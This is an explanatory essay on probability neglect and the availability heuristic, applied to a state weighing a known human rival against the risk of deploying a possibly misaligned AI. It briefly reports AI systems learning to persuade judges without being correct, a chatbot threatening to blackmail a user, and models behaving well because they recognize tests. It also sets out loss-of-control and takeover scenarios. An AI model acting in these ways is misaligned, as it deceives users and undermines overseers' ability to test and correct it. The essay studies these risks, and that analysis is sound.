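# Probability neglect and vividness in weighing a human rival against the risk of misaligned AI

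## What are the two dangers, and how should they be compared?

Probability neglect is the tendency to react to how bad an outcome would be and respond too little, or not at all, to how likely it is. The legal scholar Sunstein (2002) coined the term in *Probability Neglect* to explain public reactions to terrorism, hazardous waste and genetically modified food. As artificial intelligence (AI) improves, governments may have to decide whether to rely on an AI system they do not fully trust in order to get ahead of a human enemy, and probability neglect could affect that decision. The enemy is known and has a record, while a catastrophe from an AI system that escapes human control has no precedent. If people weigh dangers partly by how easily they can picture them, they may compare these two badly even when they have the right figures.

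### The choice

Suppose a state is losing ground to a hostile neighbor. It has access to an AI system that could find weaknesses in the neighbor's computer networks and plan operations faster than any human staff. Using the system would improve the state's odds considerably, but some of the state's engineers suspect that the system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims that its makers and users did not intend and would reject. The state must decide whether to use it anyway. An alliance, a rebel movement, or a company with a bitter competitor could face the same choice. In each case the human opponent is a visible rival, a known adversary whose intentions and past acts people can point to.

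AI systems can become misaligned without anyone intending it. Developers train modern systems on data and feedback, and cannot fully predict how they will behave. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, describes two ways training can go wrong. Sometimes developers set a goal that is a poor stand-in for the one they had in mind. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human judges that they were correct, but no better at being correct. In other cases the goal is fine, but the system draws the wrong lesson from its examples. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

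A misaligned system can be merely unpleasant. An early version of one leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail, hack and expose them. Nobody had intended this, but its makers stayed in control of it throughout. Loss of control is much graver, because it means people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. According to Bengio and colleagues, this would require a system that can undermine human control and tends to use that ability harmfully. People would also have to deploy it where it had the opportunity to do so.

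Rivalry most directly affects the last of these conditions. A system that answers customer complaints has few opportunities to do damage, but a state in a conflict has reasons to connect its AI to critical networks and let it act without asking permission each time, because doing so gives the state an advantage. Bengio and colleagues list strategic pressure among the forces that shape deployment, along with the expectation that early adopters will keep their lead.

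The state in the example only suspects misalignment, and it may be unable to find out for sure. AI models now regularly recognize when someone is testing them, so good behavior in a test is weak evidence of good behavior afterwards. The state also can't rely on an expert consensus, because some specialists consider loss of control implausible while others think it could lead to human extinction.

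At least one government has already ranked the two kinds of risk. The US Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), a January 9 memo from the secretary to senior Pentagon leaders, says that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". It also instructs them to approach risk tradeoffs as if the country were at war, and calls for the means to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release. The memo gives no probability for either risk and no estimate of the damage. It also does not define "alignment", so "imperfect alignment" could mean loss of control or just a model that follows instructions poorly. The ranking may be right, but readers have no way to check it or to tell whether a bias lies behind it.

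### Vividness, salience and two kinds of error

Two of the terms that psychologists use here describe the danger as it reaches people, and two describe what people then do with it.

*Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) quotes the definition of vividness that most researchers use, from the psychologists Nisbett and Ross. They define vivid information as "emotionally interesting", concrete enough to provoke images, and close to its audience in space, time or sensory experience. A photograph of a burned-out house is vivid in this sense, but a table of fire losses that includes the house is not.

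Salience is how much something stands out from its surroundings. One red light on a panel of green ones is salient, but if all the others turn red, it no longer stands out, even though it is as bright as before.

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples of it come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) introduced the idea in *Availability*, with the example of a driver who passes an overturned car by the side of the road. For a while afterwards, an accident seems more likely to the driver, although the roads are no more dangerous than before. The habit is sensible on the whole, since common events are usually easier to recall than rare ones, but it misleads when something other than frequency makes an event easy to recall.

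People can misjudge how likely something is even when they are not afraid of it. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, but 105 of the 152 said that most of them were more common as the first, presumably because it is much easier to think of words that begin with K than of words with K in the middle. When an event has no past examples to recall, as with a first AI catastrophe, people may instead judge its likelihood by how easily they can picture it concretely.

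Probability neglect is a different fault. Sunstein describes travelers who stop flying after a crash that looks like terrorism. Some of them acknowledge that the statistical risk is exceedingly small and still refuse to board. They estimate the risk correctly but don't use the estimate when they decide. The effect is strongest with affect-rich outcomes, which stir strong feelings. In the best-known experiment, people would pay nearly as much to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock as to avoid a 99% chance.

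Availability therefore distorts people's estimate of a probability, whereas probability neglect distorts how they use that estimate. Sunstein's *Fear and Liberty* (2004) makes the same distinction when explaining how public fear can lead to unjustified limits on civil liberties. Sunstein concedes in the earlier essay that in practice it is often hard to tell which error is at work. A vivid image can cause both at once, making a disaster seem more likely and its likelihood seem irrelevant.

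Probability neglect can also produce too little concern. People who pay no attention to probability may treat a risk as nonexistent even though it is far from trivial over a lifetime. Sunstein calls such risks "off-screen". A slightly more probable risk can be on-screen and change how people behave. If officials dread the rival but disregard AI takeover, the rival is on-screen for them and AI takeover is off-screen.

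### A worked example

The standard way to compare two dangers is by expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $900 has an expected loss of 90 cents, while for a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing the same sum it is just under one cent. A cautious person might reasonably pay more than the expected loss to remove either risk, but it would be strange to pay the same amount for both.

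The same arithmetic applies to the state and its suspect AI system. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Defeat by the rival counts as a loss of 100, and an AI takeover, the extreme form of loss of control in which AI systems gain lasting power over people, counts as a loss of 1,000. If the state refuses the AI, it faces a 40% chance of defeat. Accepting the AI lowers that chance to 10% but adds a 5% chance of takeover.

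| Option | Expected loss from defeat | Expected loss from AI takeover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the AI | 0.40 × 100 = 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Accept the AI | 0.10 × 100 = 10 | 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 | 60 |

Refusing is better, by 40 to 60. The AI removes 30 units of expected loss from the rival and adds 50 of its own.

Now suppose the people deciding don't give the takeover its full weight. Let *a* be an attention weight, from 0 if they ignore the danger to 1 if they count it in full. Multiplying the takeover term by *a* makes the expected loss from accepting appear to be 10 + 50*a*, while the expected loss from refusing is still 40. Accepting therefore looks better whenever *a* is below 0.6. At a weight of 0.2, the expected loss from accepting appears to be 20, half that from refusing, even though everyone deciding would still put the chance of takeover at 5% if asked.

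Availability can lead to the same wrong choice. If the weight stays at 1 but the deciders find a takeover so hard to imagine that they put its chance at 2%, accepting seems to have an expected loss of 10 + 20 = 30, and it again looks better than refusing. This happens whenever their estimate is below 3%. Overestimating the danger from the rival can have the same effect. Someone who vividly remembers the rival's last attack might put the chance of defeat without the AI at 70%, so that refusing seems to have an expected loss of 70, against 60 for accepting. An outsider who saw only the decision could not tell whether the deciders had a mistaken estimate or were neglecting a sound one. Asking them for their probabilities would help, since people will report the estimate they hold even if they neglect it when deciding.

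The group may also give the rival less than full weight. If the rival's weight is *r*, the AI seems to remove 30*r* and add 50*a*, so the decision depends on the ratio of *a* to *r*. A group that underweighted both dangers equally would still rank the options correctly.

The example simplifies a great deal by treating the probabilities as known, whereas Bengio and colleagues call the likelihood of loss of control unusually ambiguous. When no one can put a number on a danger, expected loss is not the only defensible rule. Sunstein allows that people might then do well to concentrate on the worst case. Here that rule also favors refusal, since the worst result of accepting is ten times as bad as the worst result of refusing.

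The example also assumes that refusing adds no AI risk. A real rival may be building AI systems too, and those could be misaligned. If refusing left a 2% chance of takeover by the rival's AI, the expected loss from refusing would rise from 40 to 60, and the two options would tie.

The size of the harms is also a judgment. If takeover counted as 500 instead of 1,000, the expected harm of accepting would be 35, and accepting would be the better choice even with every danger given full weight. So accepting a doubtful AI system to hold off an enemy does not by itself show that a group is biased, since it may have different estimates that are also reasonable.

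### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that people facing a choice like this one give nearly full weight to the visible rival and little to the AI danger. An early form of the idea appears in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, a book chapter by Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. People who live on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst they need to worry about. Yudkowsky suggests that people may likewise underestimate the risk of human extinction because it has never happened. He also supposes that people might pay more for diplomacy to prevent China from waging war with nanotechnology than for a defense against nanotechnological attack from any source. The defense covers more cases, but it is less vivid because it involves no specific enemy.

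The chapter reports no test of either conjecture. The China example also compares one danger with and without a named enemy, rather than an enemy with a machine.

Probability neglect alone does not predict the pattern either. An AI takeover is frightening, and people who imagine one might give it more weight than a 5% chance deserves. Neglect could also make people less willing to accept an AI system as protection against the rival. Someone who dreads defeat about as much at 10% as at 40% gets little relief from a system that lowers the chance from 40% to 10%. A system that promises to eliminate the threat is more tempting, because people will pay far more to eliminate a risk than to reduce a larger one by the same amount. The hypothesis therefore depends on whether people find the rival easier to picture and seldom picture the AI danger, which cannot be established by arithmetic. Even if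 both are true, that does not settle whether the unequal weights are a mistake.

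## Do frightening outcomes make people ignore how likely they are?

The evidence for probability neglect comes mainly from experiments that compare something people feel strongly about with a sum of money. If strong feelings make people neglect probability, a change in the odds should matter less for a painful shock than for a fine. Several experiments have found this pattern, but a far larger study failed to replicate one result from the paper that started the research.

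### Kisses and electric shocks

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked 40 people to choose between a kiss from their favorite movie star and $50. Of those who imagined they would certainly get their choice, 35% chose the kiss, compared with 70% of those who imagined having only a 1% chance of getting it. Cutting both chances by the same factor should not change which prize is better. The reversal suggested that a low probability reduces the appeal of an exciting prize less than it reduces the appeal of cash.

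Another of their studies used an unpleasant outcome. Participants imagined an experiment that carried some chance of either a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock" or a $20 penalty. They then said how much they would pay to avoid taking part. The median answers were:

| Chance of the bad outcome | To avoid the $20 penalty | To avoid the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

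Raising the chance from 1% to 99% multiplied the payment to avoid the $20 penalty by 18, but the payment to avoid the shock by only about 1.4. Thinking the shock was worse than losing $20 doesn't fully explain this difference. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in a draft of *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, mention a median payment of $19.86, apparently to avoid a certain shock. If avoiding a certain shock was worth about $20, a 1% chance of one had an expected loss of about 20 cents, yet people would pay $7 to avoid it. Going from 99% to certainty also seems to have added almost $10 to the payment, while going from 1% to 99% added $3.

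Rottenstreich and Hsee concluded that with emotionally charged outcomes, people react strongly to the difference between impossible and possible, and between probable and certain, but less to differences in between. *How Categorization Shapes the Probability Weighting* (2020) describes how mental images could produce this pattern. People considering a 0% chance of a car crash picture a safe car, but at any higher chance they picture a crash, which looks much the same at 10% as at 20%.

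Measurements of people's feelings fit this account. Sunstein describes experiments in which people waited for a shock after learning how strong and how likely it would be. Their physiological reactions varied with the strength of the shock but not with its probability. In a related study, people named the highest price they would pay for various risky investments. Their reported worry barely changed with the probability of a loss, but their prices did. So probability can have little effect on people's feelings and still affect their decisions.

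### How a probability becomes a weight

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed to describe how people actually choose between gambles, makes it possible to state the claim exactly. In this theory people don't multiply the value of an outcome by its probability. They multiply it by a decision weight, and probability weighting is the rule that turns one into the other. A standard version of the rule is

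w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

where p is the stated probability and w(p) is its weight. The number γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the weight responds to changes in probability. The number δ (delta) raises or lowers the weights as a whole. If both equal 1, the weight is simply the probability. As γ falls, the curve becomes flatter in the middle and steeper at the two ends. If γ reached 0, every chance other than 0% and 100% would get the same weight, so complete neglect is the extreme case of flat weighting.

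Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, fitted this formula to choices about monetary losses and about the side effects of medicines. For money, the average γ was 0.49 and the average δ was 1.72. A 10% chance of losing money therefore gets a weight of 1.72 × 0.1^0.49 = 0.557, divided by 0.557 + 0.9^0.49 = 1.506, which is 0.37. For side effects the averages were 0.34 and 5.58. The same calculation gives these weights:

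| Stated chance | Weight for a monetary loss | Weight for a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| 40% | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| 99% | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Raising the probability from 1% to 99% adds 0.79 to the weight of a monetary loss but only 0.42 to the weight of a side effect. Side effects also have higher weights at every probability level, and the gap is largest at 1%. Participants differed a great deal, so the table shows the general pattern, and few individuals would match its exact numbers.

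### Arsenic in drinking water

Sunstein tested the idea on a more realistic danger. He asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago for the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was 1 in 1,000,000 for some students and 1 in 100,000 for others. At each risk level, one group read only that the risk was of cancer, and another read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and ate away at the internal organs. Each student picked one of seven amounts, from $0 to "$800 or more". Zeckhauser and Sunstein later ran the same experiment on 67 students at Harvard Law School. The table gives the mean payment in each group, with the median in parentheses.

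| Risk eliminated | Chicago, plain | Chicago, emotional | Harvard, plain | Harvard, emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71.25 ($25) | $132.95 ($100) | $59.21 ($25) | $211.67 ($200) |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194.44 ($100) | $241.30 ($100) | $241.25 ($100) | $250 ($100) |

At Chicago, the tenfold increase in risk raised the mean payment by $123 (173%) with the plain description and by $108 (81%) with the emotional one. The difference between those increases was not statistically significant, and Sunstein calls the result inconclusive but suggestive. The dollar increases were similar, and the percentage was smaller in the emotional groups mostly because those groups already paid more for the smaller risk. The median in the emotional groups stayed at $100, but the nearest alternatives on the form were $50 and $200, so a moderate change could easily leave the median the same.

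The Harvard results are closer to what the theory predicts. The mean payment quadrupled with the plain description but rose by only 18% with the emotional one, for which the median fell. In the abstract of the published version of *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) write that willingness to pay for removing the vividly described risk "did not vary despite a 10-fold variation in risk". That claim is too strong even for the Harvard data. They found no statistically significant difference, but only 28 students read the emotional description, and a sample that small could miss a sizable effect. The claim fits the Chicago data poorly, since the mean there rose by 81%.

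Another summary, in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010), gives the Chicago medians for the emotional description as $100 and $200. The second figure appears to be an error, since Sunstein's original table has $100 for both. The $200 figure matches the Harvard results.

The same abstract reports a second experiment, in which Harvard students named a price for accepting the risk of a real electric shock. If their price was low enough, they would be paid and face that risk. Among those who would face it that day, the median price was $50 whether the chance of a shock was 1% or 100%. The mean was about twice as high when the shock was certain, but a few very large demands inflated the means, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is striking evidence of insensitivity to probability, though it doesn't show that emotion caused it,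 because no group named a price for risking an equivalent monetary loss. The result also fits poorly with Rottenstreich and Hsee's claim that people are especially sensitive to certainty.

People respond weakly to small probabilities even when they are calm, so testing the effect of fear needs a comparison with something less emotional. Sunstein cites a study in which people would pay about the same for insurance against a risk of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 10,000,000. Each person saw only one of these figures, and a tiny probability means little without another to compare it with. But even when people saw more than one probability, in a survey about fatal risks, more than 40% of respondents offered the same amount despite a large difference in probability.

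One comparison varied the emotion by using nuclear waste, which provoked outrage, and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps naturally into basements. People reacted the same way to a 1 in 100,000 risk from nuclear waste as to a 1 in 1,000,000 risk, but with radon the difference in risk affected their reactions. Changing the source from radon to nuclear waste affected perceived threat and willingness to act about as much as a 4,000-fold increase in risk. Zeckhauser and Sunstein point out that neglect may not be the only reason. People may object to someone exposing them to waste at all, and want compensation for that however small the risk.

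### A failed replication

Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated the kiss experiment with 7,218 people as part of *Many Labs 2*, a project that retested 28 published findings in laboratories around the world. When the prize was unlikely, 47% chose the kiss, compared with 51% when it was certain. The original effect was large, with a standardized difference (d) of 0.74. The new effect was tiny and in the opposite direction (d = −0.08). Because the original study had only 40 participants, its result was barely distinguishable from no effect.

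This is a serious problem for the general theory, which predicts the same pattern for pleasant and unpleasant outcomes. It doesn't settle whether fear makes people ignore probability, because Klein and colleagues did not repeat the shock study, and comparing a 1% chance with certainty cannot show how people treat the probabilities in between. FORRT's atlas of replications lists no other attempt to repeat any of the paper's experiments. The $7 and $10 prices that writers on probability neglect often cite therefore still rest on the original study.

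### Ignoring probability or weighting it differently

Later researchers improved the design by having the same people make two sets of choices, one between emotional outcomes and one between sums of money they had set as equivalent to those outcomes. Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, first asked students at the University of Basel how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 side effects of a medicine. For example, a student who would pay 20 francs to avoid a fever and 25 to avoid insomnia would then choose between a drug with a 15% chance of causing fever and one with a 10% chance of causing insomnia. In a separate task, the same student would choose between a 15% chance of losing 20 francs and a 10% chance of losing 25.

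The expected losses are 3 francs and 2.50 francs, so someone who multiplied each loss by its probability would choose insomnia in the first task and the 25-franc gamble in the second. Someone who ignored the probabilities and compared only the worst outcomes, a strategy called minimax, would choose fever and the 20-franc gamble. In a separate study about hotel extras, such as a sea view or a massage, the equivalent strategy was to pick the option whose best outcome was better.

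Pachur and colleagues then worked out which strategy best matched each person's choices. Those who fitted neither are missing from the table.

| Study | Outcomes | Best fit: expected value (money → emotional outcomes) | Best fit: ignoring probability (money → emotional outcomes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (40 students) | Side effects | 60% → 30% | 5% → 45% |
| 2 (80 students) | Hotel extras | 94% → 59% | 4% → 39% |
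| 3 (96 students) | Side effects | 73% → 20% | 21% → 76% |

In the third study, students clicked boxes on a screen to reveal probabilities and outcomes. When the outcomes were money, they opened each kind of box about 5.5 times per choice. When the outcomes were side effects, they looked at outcomes 4.5 times and at probabilities 4.0 times, so they paid less attention to probability but did not ignore it. Even students whose choices seemed to ignore probability completely usually checked it.

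The choices alone are also consistent with another explanation. When Pachur and colleagues fitted the weighting formula to everyone's choices together, it described the side-effect choices about as well as minimax did. The fitted γ was almost 0 in both side-effect studies, so the two explanations made nearly the same predictions. For hotel extras, γ was no lower than for money. This result and the failed kiss replication suggest that unpleasant outcomes produce flat weighting more easily than pleasant ones do.

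Suter and colleagues tried to separate the explanations by giving 82 students 44 choices about money and 44 about side effects, enough to fit the formula to each person. In the basic version of the experiment, the formula best described the money choices of 95% of the students, and minimax best described none. For side effects, the formula was best for 29% and minimax for 31%, while neither described the remaining 40% better than guessing. Some people seem to disregard probability when the outcome is unpleasant, but they were a minority in this study.

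Suter and colleagues tested whether people neglect the odds of insomnia because it is hard to multiply insomnia by 10%. They showed half the students the price they had put on each side effect. Seeing the prices made little difference, which counts against the idea that the lack of a number is the main problem.

It is harder to be sure that emotion is the cause. Students rated how upset they would be on a ten-point scale, averaging 6.3 for the side effects and 5.7 for the matching monetary losses. That is a small gap to explain such different choices. Suter and colleagues also found flatter probability weighting for the more upsetting outcomes within each category. But the more upsetting monetary losses were also much bigger, with a median of 200 francs against 15, so their size could be responsible.

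All these medical choices were imaginary. *Money does not stink* (von Helversen, Coppin and Scheibehenne, 2020) used real consequences. Students in Geneva smelled odors such as old socks and sulfur, and said how much they would pay to avoid smelling each one again for a minute. They then chose between gambles with odors and gambles with matching amounts of money, knowing that one of their decisions would be carried out. Among the 48 students with usable answers, probability affected choices less for odors than for money.

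Other experiments with real consequences have had mixed results. Von Helversen and colleagues review four studies that broadly agree with the experiments on imagined outcomes, two that found no effect and one that found the opposite. They also describe two studies in which people facing real electric shocks weighted probabilities much as others do with money. Neither study made its own comparison with money, but they are an important counterexample because a shock is the outcome most often used to illustrate probability neglect.

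There is good evidence that people often respond less to probability when an outcome is unpleasant than when it is an equivalent loss of money. The evidence that they ignore probability entirely is much weaker. The size of the effect varies widely between studies, and most participants were students making decisions about minor harms to themselves. Sunstein claims only that strong feelings make large differences in probability matter less than they should, not that people are usually indifferent to them. Applying these findings to officials considering a military defeat is an extrapolation.

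### Partial and decisive protection

People place extra value on eliminating a risk entirely. Zeckhauser and Sunstein cite an example from prospect theory in which people imagine playing Russian roulette. Most would pay substantially more to remove the only bullet from a six-chamber gun than to reduce the number of bullets from four to three, though both changes lower the chance of being shot by the same amount. Assuming flat probability weights, we can calculate how the same preference could affect the choice about the AI.

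In the opening example, the state faced a 40% chance of defeat without the AI and a 10% chance with it, and defeat counted as a loss of 100. Suppose dread of the rival flattens the weights, so that a 40% chance gets a weight of 0.5, a 10% chance gets 0.4, and a 0% chance gets 0. These weights are invented, but they have the same general shape as the fitted weights for side effects. The table adds a third option, an AI system that would remove the threat completely.

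| Option | Chance of defeat | Expected loss from defeat | Apparent loss with flat weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the AI | 40% | 40 | 50 |
| Accept an AI that helps | 10% | 10 | 40 |
| Accept a decisive AI | 0% | 0 | 0 |

With accurate weights, the helpful AI removes 30 units of loss and the decisive AI removes 40. Flat weights make these reductions seem to be 10 and 50, so the helpful AI looks much less useful than it is and the decisive AI looks more useful.

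Either system would also bring the expected loss of 50 from AI takeover. With flat weights, the state accepts the helpful AI only if its attention weight for takeover is below 0.2, down from 0.6, so it must nearly ignore that danger. For the decisive AI, the threshold rises from 0.8 to 1, so a state that gave takeover even slightly less than full weight would accept.

Probability neglect therefore favors accepting AI help mainly when people believe the help will be decisive, and even then only if they dread the rival and not an AI takeover. If the state gave the 5% chance of takeover a weight of 0.3, for example, that risk would look like a loss of 300, and the state would refuse either system.

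Flat weighting also makes overconfidence about the AI more harmful. Suppose an adviser tells the state that the system will end the threat, when a 10% chance of defeat would remain. This false promise makes the system look 10 units better than it is under accurate weights, but 40 units better under flat weights. The 40-unit error is enough to turn a clear refusal into a tie, even when the state counts the risk of takeover in full.

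## How do people judge the likelihood of something that has never happened?

In most experiments on probability neglect, researchers tell participants the odds. Nobody can give government officials the odds of an AI takeover, so they have to estimate them without any past cases to count. People in this position can recall events that seem similar or try to imagine how the new event might happen. Both methods can lead to errors, though the evidence for some of the best-known errors is weaker than is commonly believed.

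### Counting what comes to mind

Tversky and Kahneman played people recordings of 39 names. In each recording, 19 names belonged to very famous people of one sex and 20 to less famous people of the other. Some listeners wrote down the names they could remember, averaging 12.3 of the famous names and 8.4 of the others. Another 99 listeners judged whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

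Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, looked for similar errors about real dangers. In one experiment, they told 74 people either that 50,000 Americans die each year in motor vehicle accidents or that 1,000 die from electrocution. The participants then estimated the yearly deaths from 40 other causes. The table gives the geometric mean of each group's estimates, which limits the influence of extreme answers.

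| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Estimate by those told about vehicle accidents | Estimate by those told about electrocution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | 0 | 88 | 37 |
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Floods | 205 | 863 | 627 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |

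In a study by Lichtenstein and colleagues, people overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. They attributed dozens of deaths to smallpox, which killed nobody. After the researchers allowed for this tendency, estimates were relatively high for sensational causes such as tornadoes and homicide, and relatively low for quiet causes such as asthma and diabetes. The researchers suspected that news coverage contributed to this pattern. Over 184 days, a local newspaper reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide killed more people nationally. Telling participants about these sources of error did not improve their answers.

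This became a standard illustration of the availability heuristic, but an important part of it did not replicate. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) compared the original American data with later data from Germany and Switzerland. The media gave too much prominence to dramatic causes of death in all three countries, but people's estimates showed the same distortion only in the American data. The combined data were about seven times as probable if people misjudged dramatic and undramatic causes alike as if they misjudged them differently. Apart from the true figures, the best predictor of people's estimates was how many deaths from each cause they could recall among people they knew.

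Pachur compared how people ranked the causes, so the analysis could miss errors that leave the order unchanged. It also doesn't rule out that news affects how worried people feel. Still, the analysis weakens the simple explanation that constant coverage of a hostile state makes its attack seem too likely. Officials who lost friends in the last war may overestimate the danger from the rival more than officials who have only read about it every day, but neither group knows anyone who died in an AI takeover.

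### Imagining how it could happen

Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when an event seems so unusual that no past case looks relevant, people try to construct a scenario that leads from the present to the event. The event seems likely if a convincing scenario comes to mind and nearly impossible if none does. They presented this as speculation and did not test it.

Tversky and Kahneman also suggested that once people have thought of a compelling scenario, they find it harder to think of others, especially ones that end differently. A general staff with a detailed picture of the rival's invasion might therefore be slow to think of an AI system disabling its controls. But familiarity with an enemy may not always make the enemy seem more dangerous. They pointed out that players in a conflict can think of their own plans more easily than their opponent's, so the players may expect too little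 initiative and imagination from the other side.

Later experiments showed that imagining an event can make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) reported an experiment with 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election. Students who imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning became more inclined to predict that candidate's victory. In other experiments, people who imagined being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them, and homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when they later had the chance.

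A scenario can also mislead professionals. Yudkowsky describes an experiment at a forecasting congress. One group of analysts estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. The second group gave significantly higher figures, even though every case in which both events happen is also a case in which relations are suspended. The invasion gave the second group an easily pictured reason for the suspension, and it involved a familiar enemy.

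People could imagine all of these events fairly easily. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012, first published in 1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues studied what happens when imagining is difficult. Imagining a disease with easily pictured symptoms made people think they were more likely to catch it, but trying to imagine one with hard-to-picture symptoms made it seem less likely.

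This result separates the content of people's thoughts from how easily the thoughts come. Someone who struggles to imagine a disease still ends up with more thoughts about it than someone who never tries. If only the content mattered, struggling to imagine the disease should not make it seem less likely, so people seem to treat the difficulty itself as evidence that the disease is unlikely.

Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) make the same distinction about memory. When people are asked whether there are large parts of their childhood they cannot remember, they could answer based on how much they recall or how easy recalling it feels. These can conflict, because a person who tries to list many childhood events will remember more of them but find the last few hard to recall.

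People can also sense how hard something will be to bring to mind before they try. Tversky and Kahneman gave people seven seconds to estimate how many items in a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, they could name in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the estimates correlated at 0.93 with the number people actually named. An official might similarly sense that an AI takeover is hard to imagine and dismiss it without trying.

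If an AI takeover resembles the disease with obscure symptoms, asking officials to imagine one could make them less worried, so scenario exercises intended as a remedy could backfire. However, one experiment on a disease is weak evidence for a claim about AI, and the effects of imagining can differ from person to person. In a 2021 study of Covid, cited in MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks*, imagining a personalized scenario raised the perceived risk of transmission selectively among older adults.

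### A model of memory and simulation

In *Imagining the Future*, Bordalo, Burro and colleagues (2024) combine recall and imagination in one mathematical model. They are interested in new dangers that people have little or no direct experience of, and they mention the arrival of AI as one source of such dangers.

The model starts with retrieval. When someone considers an event H, such as dying from Covid after catching it, experiences that resemble H are more likely to come to mind. The probability of recalling a particular experience e is

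r(e) = S(e) / Σ S(u)

where S(e) is the similarity between e and H, from 0 to 1, and the sum in the denominator covers every experience u in the person's memory.

The denominator also produces interference, in which a more easily recalled memory blocks another. The recall probabilities have to add up to 1, so each new memory that resembles H at all reduces the chance of recalling the others. Similarly, in memory experiments, people who have just heard the word "milk" and must name white things in a kitchen think of yogurt more readily than paper towels.

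The next step is simulation, in which the person uses the recalled experience to picture H. The experience doesn't have to be an example of H; remembering a death from pneumonia can help someone picture a death from Covid. The model assumes that σ(e), the probability that experience e lets the person picture H, rises with the similarity between e and H.

People sometimes remember a statistic instead of an experience. The average estimate across many people is therefore

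π̂ = (1 − θ)π + θ Σ r(e)σ(e)

Here π̂ is the person's estimate of the event's probability, and π is the true probability, which the model assumes anyone who remembers the statistic knows. θ, between 0 and 1, is the probability of relying on experience instead of the statistic. The sum adds up, over all the person's experiences, the chance of recalling each one times the chance that it helps the person picture the event.

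Similarity therefore affects both how people recall memories and how well they can use them to simulate the event. An additional memory raises the estimate if it helps the person picture the event more than their existing memories do on average, and lowers it if it helps less, because it takes the place of better ones.

### Covid and cyberattacks

The model grew out of three surveys that Bordalo and colleagues ran in 2020 with 4,525 Americans. Participants estimated how many of every 1,000 people who caught Covid would die. The median estimate was 3.3% and the mean was 8.6%, whereas scientists at the time estimated about 0.68%.

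The errors varied with experiences that had nothing to do with Covid. People who had been in hospital for another reason during the past year gave a mean estimate of 11.8%, compared with 7.9% for everyone else. Younger participants gave higher estimates than older ones, although their actual risk was much lower. Those aged 18 to 30 put their own risk of death at 8% on average, when it was about 0.01%. Those over 69 put theirs at 3.6%, when it was about 4.7%.

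Bordalo and colleagues explain both results by similarity. A recent hospital stay is enough like a Covid death to help people picture one. Older people have decades of other memories, many of troubles they survived, which make a Covid death harder to picture. In the last two surveys, people who had been through more hardships unrelated to their own health, such as poverty, military service or a dangerous job, also gave lower estimates. The gap in estimates between people who had been through all four hardships on the list and people who had been through none was about as large as the gap between people in a state with 17,000 Covid deaths and people in a state with none.

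At the start of the survey, participants also estimated how many Americans have red hair. The third who gave the highest estimates put the Covid death rate at 12.2%, compared with 7.0% for the third who gave the lowest. Bordalo and colleagues interpret a high red-hair estimate as a sign that someone relies heavily on experience, meaning a high θ.

Surveys like these can't establish that the memories caused the estimates, so in May 2023 the researchers ran an experiment with 3,000 people. The danger this time was a cyberattack that significantly disrupted power lines, hospitals, banks or other critical infrastructure. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups first said whether they had been through a particular misfortune, which was identity theft for one group, money trouble for another, and losing a loved one to illness for the third. Anyone who had been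 through it also answered a few questions about it. The fourth group went straight to the main questions.

Everyone then estimated the chance that a cyberattack would seriously affect them in the next five years, and how many of 1,000 people like them it would affect. At the end, they rated how similar various experiences were to a cyberattack. The table shows the average ratings, along with the effects on the estimates in standard deviations.

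| Experience | Similarity to a cyberattack (1 to 7) | Effect of a prompt to recall it | Effect of having had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity theft | 5.95 | +0.22 | +0.40 |
| Money trouble | 3.22 | +0.12 | +0.30 |
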